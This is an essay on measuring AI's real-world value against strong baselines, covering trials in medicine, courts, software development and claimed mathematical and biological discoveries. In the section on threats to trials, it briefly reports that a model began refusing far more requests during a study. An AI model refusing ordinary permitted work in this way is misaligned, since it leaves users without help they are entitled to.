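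These ranks overstate how well the agents did. A team's score on each problem depended on its rank among the teams that submitted a solution, from 1 for the best to nearly 0 for the worst, and a team that submitted nothing got 0. A team that finished in the middle on every problem would score about 0.5 overall. The median team scored only 0.156, so many teams must have skipped a lot of problems. The best agent scored 0.510, roughly average among the teams that attempted each problem, while the best team scored 0.860.

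However, the agents had only ten minutes per problem, less than three hours in total. Luo and colleagues also designed the synthetic data so that generic methods would do badly, and put some of the useful information in images and documents. The results show that good teams with AI beat agents working quickly when the problems reward specialist knowledge. An agent with ten days might have done much better.

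Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration beats both humans and AI alone, but they had no group of people working without AI, so we can't tell from their data how much AI helped the teams. The teams' reports suggest what people contributed. In the healthcare problems, some compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which they knew from outside the data. Several teams tried fully autonomous agents, then went back to directing the AI themselves.

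A randomised trial with judges gave yet another answer. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied judges' decisions about whether to require cash bail before trial. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a risk assessment tool's recommendations. A correct decision requires bail only from defendants who would otherwise break the rules, for example by missing a court date.

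The difficulty is that nobody knows what defendants would have done if the judge had decided differently. Randomisation gets around this when comparing judges with and without the recommendations. Suppose that each group has 1,000 cases, and that the figures are these (they are invented):

| | Released without bail | Of these, broke the rules | Of these, kept the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 700 | 140 | 560 |
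| Judges with recommendations | 720 | 150 | 570 |

Judges with recommendations wrongly released 10 more people than judges without them, and correctly released 10 more. The cases with and without recommendations should include about the same number of defendants who would keep the rules, so 10 more correct releases mean 10 fewer people who had to post bail needlessly. The recommendations therefore made no difference to the total number of errors.

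In the actual trial, the risk assessment tool's recommendations did not improve the accuracy of judges' decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. Judges working without AI are therefore the strongest baseline for that court, and any new tool should have to beat them even if the court already has a risk assessment tool.

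Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider research on criminal courts and finds that AI recommendations have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly decide as they would have anyway, even an excellent tool can't improve their decisions much. A developer who reports only the accuracy of the tool's predictions would miss this problem.

### Do doctors make medical AI worse?

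In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They reject the physician Robert Wachter's view that doctors using AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". In the opening, reproduced on Khosla Ventures' website, they argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

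Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two studies comparing AI with doctors. In one, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In the other, physicians assessed 159 simulated consultations and judged Google's system AMIE better than doctors at drawing out patients' complaints, by 97% to 50%.

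These studies compare AI with doctors who aren't using it, so they help to show that AI can outperform doctors, but not that it outperforms doctors who have the same AI. For the second claim, Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The 2025 review found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. This suggests that doctors added nothing on average, which is a weaker conclusion than saying they did harm.

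The 2024 review supports the stronger claim, but mainly for workflows in which a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. It had very little evidence about workflows that give doctors and AI separate jobs. Emanuel and his co-authors mention two reasons why doctors might do badly when they have the final say. People, especially experts, tend to override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate, and doctors who rely on AI may lose some of their own skill.

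They also cite chess, which supports their prediction less well. According to Medical Economics, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and AI alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. If the teams were still ahead for part of that time, people remained useful partners for years after computers had overtaken them. Medicine could go through a similar period.

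John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) by asking whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, and whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. That week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including preserving trust through human connection and exercising clinical judgement, according to the AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*.

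Whyte is right that diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job, and comparing diagnoses leaves out the rest. But he doesn't address the essay's central question of whether a doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis makes it more or less accurate. A hospital could accept both arguments by letting AI make certain diagnoses while doctors examine patients, explain the options and take responsibility for the care. To test this arrangement, researchers would have to compare it with both AI alone and doctors who have the final say.

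Both sides have something at stake. Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla, another co-author, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The AMA represents doctors. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

### Trying the model, then fixing its work

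So far the comparisons have mostly been about accuracy. A workflow can also be worth having because it saves time, and the time people spend checking the AI's work then becomes part of the comparison. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, give a simple way to calculate it for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert asks the model to do a task and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, she does the whole task by hand:

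expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × time by hand

The same formula works for money. Suppose a task takes 7 hours by hand, a review takes 1.5 hours, and the model's own time is negligible. If the expert accepts a new model's work 40% of the time, the task takes 1.5 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.7 hours on average, 1.3 hours less than by hand.

But if the expert was already using an earlier model with an acceptance rate of 30%, each task took her 1.5 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.4 hours, so the new model saves her only 0.7 hours. The review time is the same in both workflows, so the saving is the increase in the acceptance rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand.

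The earlier model is the right baseline only if it was faster than working by hand. A model saves time only if its acceptance rate is higher than the review time divided by the time the task takes by hand, which in this example is 1.5 / 7, or 21%. If the earlier model's acceptance rate was 15%, using it took 7.45 hours on average, compared with 7 hours by hand. The right baseline is then working by hand, and the new model saves the full 1.3 hours.

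In GDPval, doing a task by hand took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's work took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to an expert's as the acceptance rate. The results cover OpenAI models from 2025 and earlier, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current models.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Speed-up ignoring review and failures | Speed-up with one try, then fixing |
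|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 produces a document 90 times faster than an expert. When review and failures are included, it saves about 44 minutes per task compared with working by hand, and about 13 minutes compared with using o3 in the same way. Using GPT-4o takes longer than working by hand.

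Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking for new attempts before giving up. In that case, the speed-up for GPT-5 rises to 1.39 times. Their formula assumes every attempt at a task has the same chance of success. In the 7-hour example, allowing a second attempt would reduce the expected time from 5.7 hours to 4.9.

That assumption could be badly wrong. If the model always succeeds on 40% of tasks and never on the others, a second attempt only adds another review, and the expected time rises to 6.6 hours. The expert should have stopped after one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the formula underestimates the model, because a person can improve the instructions after a failure and will review the next attempt faster. Which effect is larger depends on the work, and a firm could find out by recording how often second attempts succeed.

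The acceptance rate also depends on how good the work has to be. When other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 lost, they judged about 29% of its answers bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but worse than the human's. If an expert accepted everything usable, she would redo at most about 18% of all tasks, and GPT-5 would make her roughly twice as fast instead of 12% faster. But the work would often be worse than her own, so the comparison would no longer be at equal quality.

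The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every serious mistake. About 3% of the answers in that sample were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the harm from missing one could far outweigh the time saved. Nobody in this calculation did their job with the model, so trials with working software developers are a better guide to real savings.

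## Does a better result on a task change outcomes in practice?

A new system changes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it, and nobody can observe both cases. If a clinic uses AI to help read a woman's scan, no one can see how she would have fared if the clinic had read it without AI.

A randomised trial solves this problem for groups, though not for individuals. Researchers use chance to decide who gets the new system, so the groups should be similar on average in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure. The difference between their average results then estimates

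effect = E[Y(new)] − E[Y(control)]

Y(new) is the result a person would have with the new system, Y(control) is the result the same person would have in the control condition, and E is the average over everyone in the trial. If the control group uses the strongest practical baseline, the effect is the gain from adopting the new system. As in the contract example, a weaker control condition usually makes the effect larger than that gain.

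### Threats to a trial

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had worked on 16 different studies, six of them mainly about biology. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The specialists described several problems that are much less common in drug trials.

One is that people in the control group may use AI anyway. An interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug themselves, whereas anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. If everyone who uses AI benefits equally, the trial will measure

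measured difference = true effect × (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

Suppose AI raises scores by 10 points, 90% of the AI group use it, and 30% of the control group secretly do too. The trial will then measure a difference of only 6 points.

The interviewees suggested monitoring participants, giving them locked-down laptops, or offering an amnesty in which they can admit to using AI so that researchers can exclude their data. Excluding people can introduce bias, though. If those who were struggling most were the most likely to cheat, the control group will look better without them. Reporting the results both with and without the rule-breakers is safer.

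Control participants can also benefit indirectly, for example when a classmate passes on a strategy learned from a chatbot. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) advise matching the unit of randomisation to the way people influence each other. This can mean assigning whole classes or teams to one condition.

The AI model may change during the study. One interviewee's team noticed that a model had begun refusing far more requests under the same name. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between the groups is still valid, but the result applies to a changing product rather than one model. If some participants get the old version and others the new one, it is unclear what the researchers tested. Researchers can avoid these problems by keeping the same version for the whole study, but they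 often need the developer's cooperation to do so.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected a complete novice to benefit very little at first and perhaps a lot after six months of practice. Researchers can train everyone beforehand, or measure people's skill and randomise separately within each skill level. Neither method shows how well people will do after years of practice, which those deciding whether a model is safe to release often want to know.

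Finally, participants know whether they are using AI. People who expect it to help may try harder, and people who must work without it may give up sooner. Researchers can at least hide from graders which participants were assigned to use AI. The effect of expectations may not be a flaw if the goal is to predict what will happen in an ordinary office, because workers there will also know they are using AI.

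Kelly and colleagues have turned such advice into 33 guidelines under five principles. The principles cover whether the study measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, who the result applies to, whether the statistical evidence is strong enough, and whether other researchers can check it. Under the statistical principle, Kelly and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05.

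With the stricter threshold of 0.005, a study needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. At the usual threshold, a study that splits 110 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, which is also the average benefit of working with AI in the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. At the stricter threshold, the effect would have to be 0.70 standard deviations, so a typical study in this field would miss many real effects.

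### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a good model because it had a strong control condition, used a named version of the software and measured more than the AI's output. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software sent each scan to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

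*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

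| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups. The increase in detection has a p-value of 0.0021, so it would pass even the stricter threshold.

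Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which screening failed to catch in time, are closer to an outcome that matters. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as non-inferior if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The confidence interval extended to a rate 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed.

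The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

Gommers and colleagues also reported that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This sounds like better evidence of a benefit than it is. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which gives:

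- AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Standard double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the gap. The other extra cancers were either ones that would have been found later without AI or ones that would never have caused trouble. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but only women with the first kind could benefit.

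Some evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers mattered. Hernström and colleagues report that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is when doctors hope to find them. About half of the additional non-invasive cancers were high-grade, and the lowest grade did not increase. The expert panel takes the invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit, which is plausible. Comparing the two groups at later screenings would be a more direct test, because the control group should catch up if the AI was only finding cancers earlier.

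Outcomes like this are hard to study because they are rare. If AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual significance threshold. That is about eleven times as many as in MASAI, which was already very large. MASAI was also slow by the standards of AI, since its final results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined.

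A health service short of radiologists may not need proof of fewer interval cancers. It already has good evidence that it can screen with far fewer readings and find more cancers, without a large increase in the number it misses.

Other screening trials used different comparisons. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, discusses MASAI alongside two of them. In a Korean study, a single radiologist with AI support found 13.8% more cancers than a single radiologist would have found without it. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI was non-inferior to using both, and so was AI alone. The review calculates an average increase in detection of 13% across the three trials, but advises against using this figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

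This is good advice, since an average over different baselines doesn't describe the gain for any particular clinic. The ScreenTrustCAD result also suggests including a group in which AI works alone. MASAI didn't have one, so it can't show how much the radiologists in its AI group contributed.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Software is harder to study than screening because developers choose their own tools and can tell whether they have AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

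Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers couldn't appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because they had listed the tasks beforehand. Since the researchers randomised tasks rather than people, each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability mattered less.

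Developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Without AI, they could still use search engines and conventional autocomplete. The average results, scaled to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, were as follows.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
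| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers worked more slowly with AI but still believed afterward that it had saved them time. This is a strong reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

The 19% slowdown has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. If this is a standard 95% interval, the p-value is roughly 0.03, which is below the usual threshold but above the one Kelly and colleagues recommend. Contamination was probably not a serious problem, since Becker and colleagues found only 3 breaches of the rules in the 54 screen recordings they checked.

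Developers could ignore the AI, so a developer who knew exactly when it would help should not have been slower on average, unless she was willing to take longer to make the job easier. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism about the AI was one of five factors that contributed to the slowdown. Another was that the developers knew their projects extremely well, which made working without AI a strong baseline. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the AI lacked much of the developers' unwritten knowledge. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

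These results are for early-2025 tools, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that they might not apply to later models, new projects or developers who don't know the code. The results are now poor evidence about whether AI slows developers down, but the gap between what people believed and what happened is still a useful warning.

### A control group that nobody wants to join

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in a February 2026 update. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

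The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* exaggerates in reporting that METR could not repeat its study, because METR collected data on more than 800 tasks. However, some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

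Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to 1 hour each and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the most tedious tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than its figures suggest, but it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

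Losing this control group matters less to a firm deciding whether to upgrade, because it can compare the new tool with the one its developers already use. Developers would probably be much happier to join a trial in which both groups had AI. But METR wants to know how much AI as a whole has accelerated software development, which still requires knowing what people would have done without AI.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed sets of tasks. METR also published a survey in May 2026, according to The Next Web. A survey avoids the recruitment problem, but the 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

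### From code to users

Even if developers write code faster, their users may not notice. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that set a target in June 2025 of doubling the pull requests its engineers completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

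This figure includes everything else that changed at the company over the year. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change among other developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate was 1.46 times as many pull requests at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial. Other methods, which average over all the months since each developer started, gave increases of 14% to 42%.

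The additional pull requests seem to have been real work. Their median size grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the codebase created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older parts. This is consistent with METR's 2025 trial, which covered only large, mature projects and found that AI slowed developers down.

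However, all this code still needed review. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to make up for the decline in human review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a larger collection, with at least 54,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. But the difference in review between pull requests with and without traces of AI disappeared after adjustment for contributor, so AI may not be the direct cause.

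A company can get past a review bottleneck by reviewing less, but this may cause problems later. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers had to undo, so quality did not suddenly collapse. They could not measure slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, and had no measure of whether the company's customers were better off.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

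The gap between coding and releases is about what we would expect if coding is only part of the work. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole process becomes when one part speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it has become. An increase of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast. If coding had originally taken about 36% of the time needed for a release and nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30%. This is a rough illustration, because 180% is the largest increase in coding activity and some of the additional code may have been less useful.

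Downloads depend on how much new software people want, which developers can't speed up. If two developers release similar apps, they may divide the same users between them. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. They leave out programs a company writes for its own staff, and a better version of an existing program can help its users without attracting new ones.

### AI research at Anthropic

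Anthropic has reported a 52-fold speed-up on one task involving code for training AI models. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but also said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

These claims can all be true. In the invented project below, AI does one kind of task 52 times faster and helps with most of the others.

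| Part of the project | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI makes 52 times faster | 10 | 0.2 |
| Other programming | 20 | 8 |
| Deciding what to try | 20 | 15 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 30 | 30 |
| Interpreting and checking results | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 69.2 |

The project finishes 1.4 times faster. Raising the 52-fold speed-up to a thousandfold would save less than 15 more minutes. If the experiments still took 30 hours, the researchers would have to do the other 70 hours of work in 20 to halve the project's original time.

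The 52-fold figure also needs a baseline. If it compares Claude's code with the code Claude started from, a reader would still need to know how much a skilled engineer could have improved that starting code. Code that engineers have spent years optimising would probably leave much less room for improvement.

The 26% figure measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how quickly the work gets done. If everything Claude leads is additional and people produce as much as they did before, their work would make up the other 74%, and total output would be 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times its earlier level. The increase would be smaller if Claude had taken over work that people used to do, and larger if it also made people faster at the work they still lead. For total output to double, the work that people lead would also have to increase by 48%. People also spend time supervising the work Claude leads.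 The figure calls for further caution because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind it.

A finding of no sustained twofold acceleration is consistent with a smaller speed-up, such as the 1.4 times in the invented project, which could still matter a great deal over several years. Progress could also speed up abruptly if AI began to remove the remaining bottlenecks. If the project's 30 hours of experiments fell to 10, it would go from 1.4 to 2 times its original speed without any improvement in programming.

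Anthropic can't observe how its research would have gone in 2026 without Claude, so it can't easily separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff and computing power. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended using phased roll-outs, in which some people get a new product before others. An AI company could give each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early and compare their progress with the other teams'. This would measure the gain over the previous model rather than over working without AI. It would probably underestimate that gain, because the teams share code and discoveries.

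## How is a claimed discovery compared with what experts already knew?

A discovery has to be new as well as correct, so the baseline for a claimed discovery includes what people already knew. Someone who wanted the answer might have found it in the published literature, or asked a specialist who had worked it out but not published it. Failing that, they could have paid an expert to search for it with existing software for as long as the AI took. An AI system that produces an answer available in one of these ways may save time, but the result doesn't show that AI can find things people can't.

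Unpublished knowledge is the hardest part of this baseline to measure because it may exist only in drafts, seminar talks and private messages. Developers can also describe four different achievements as "solving an open problem."

| What the AI did | The best alternative | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved a known result | A literature search, or a question to the right specialist | Search under other terms and in other languages |
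| Completed an expert's nearly finished work | Waiting for the expert to finish | Ask the expert how much remained |
| Solved a neglected problem | A competent specialist working on it for a few days | Look for earlier attempts |
| Solved a problem that specialists had seriously tried | More years of the same effort, perhaps without success | Find out whether experts called it hard before the AI solved it |

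### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

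A few days earlier, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had described a similar find accurately. He reported that GPT-5 Pro had found a solution to Erdős problem 339 from about 20 years before, and he praised the model's literature search. Both men were describing retrieval, but Weil's version implied that the model could prove things mathematicians had failed to prove. Few people had searched thoroughly for solutions to most of these problems, so an "open" listing was weak evidence that a problem was hard.

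Retrieval can still be valuable. An old solution may be hard to find because its author used different terms, wrote in another language or proved the result on the way to something else. Suppose a specialist needs three hours to search the literature for each of 600 open problems. The full search would take 1,800 hours, about a year of full-time work. If a model suggests a paper for each of 50 problems and she spends half an hour checking each one, the checking takes 25 hours. Even if only ten suggestions are right, researchers can avoid spending months solving those problems again.

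These figures are invented, and the specialist's own search might have found more than ten solutions. A fair test of retrieval would give her and the model the same problems and compare how many solutions each finds per hour of her time.

### Neglected problems and famous ones

AI systems later solved Erdős problems that had no known solution. In January 2026, Tao wrote that AI had solved problem 728 more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. As far as he knew, no earlier paper contained the result, though people found similar results proved by similar methods. The solution therefore seems new, but a specialist who knew those methods could perhaps have found it too.

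The unit distance problem is a much stronger case. It asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, Bloom put the problem on his top-ten list in April 2026, partly to correct the impression that Erdős problems were all easy puzzles nobody had tried. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that a model had found a counterexample to the conjecture. Bloom had called the problem hard before he knew AI would solve it, so the result can't have influenced his judgement.

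The ten results that OpenAI released around the start of August 2026 are harder to judge. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that, according to OpenAI, no one had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade, and each solution cost less than $2,000. A decade without progress could mean that experts tried repeatedly and failed, or that hardly anyone tried. OpenAI's cost figure also leaves out what it spent on problems it didn't solve.

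In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who asked what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same resources and strong incentives. At $50 an hour, $2,000 pays for 40 hours of a mathematician's time. That might be enough to solve a neglected problem, but almost certainly not a famous one.

### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

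A discovery that is new under one set of conditions may be decades old under another. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. DeepMind presented this as the first improvement in 56 years on Volker Strassen's algorithm in this setting.

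The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, and in 1969 Strassen found one that takes 7. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again inside each block product, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

Critics soon pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had needed only 48 multiplications in 1968, and Abraham Waksman only 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses this identity:

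a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications and the left has two, but two of the three can be reused. Theprod­uct a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so each needs to be calculated only once. For 4×4 matrices, the 16 entries of the answer need 2 new multiplications each, and the 4 rows and 4 columns also need 2 each, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48.

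Expanding the right-hand side of the identity gives b₂a₂ where the left has a₂b₂. These products are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so Winograd's and Waksman's methods can't be used on blocks. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can be used on blocks within blocks to multiply matrices of any size.

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method with 47 multiplications in 2022, but that method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Weeks after AlphaEvolve's result, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) published a method with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

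| Method | Year | Multiplications for 4×4 | Works on blocks? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | No | Order of multiplication must not matter |
| Strassen, used twice | 1969 | 49 | Yes | None |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | No | Order must not matter, and halving must be possible |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | Yes | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | Yes | Complex numbers |
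| Dumas and colleagues | 2025 | 48 | Yes | Halving must be possible |

DeepMind's claim is correct if "this setting" means methods that work on blocks and with complex numbers, but not if it means any method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, because Waksman's method uses 46 multiplications.

For larger matrices, the strongest baseline is a combination of old methods. The next table gives the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 16×16 matrices of complex numbers. Waksman's method takes 316 multiplications for 8×8 matrices.

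| Method | Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen alone | 7⁴ | 2,401 |
| AlphaEvolve alone | 48² | 2,304 |
| Strassen on 8×8 blocks, Waksman inside them | 7 × 316 | 2,212 |
| AlphaEvolve on 4×4 blocks, Waksman inside them | 48 × 46 | 2,208 |

For 16×16 matrices, AlphaEvolve's method uses 97 fewer multiplications than Strassen's. When each is combined with Waksman's method, the saving is only 4 multiplications, but it grows with matrix size and reaches about 4% for 256×256 matrices.

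When Strassen's method is applied repeatedly, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.807, where n is the width of the matrix, compared with n^2.792 for AlphaEvolve's method. Mathematicians already knew of methods for which it grows as about n^2.37, although these are faster only for matrices too large to be practical. These counts ignore additions and the time a computer spends moving data. AlphaEvolve's improvement on Strassen is therefore a real discovery of a better building block of a particular kind, but it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve found the fastest way to multiply matrices.

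### The enzyme dispute

Critics can check published algorithms more easily than unpublished work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, and the argument that followed was mostly about unpublished work.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction, and estimated that this type of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

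Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. By his account, reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group found the repeating pattern more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same 2022 experiment that Claude later used as supporting evidence.

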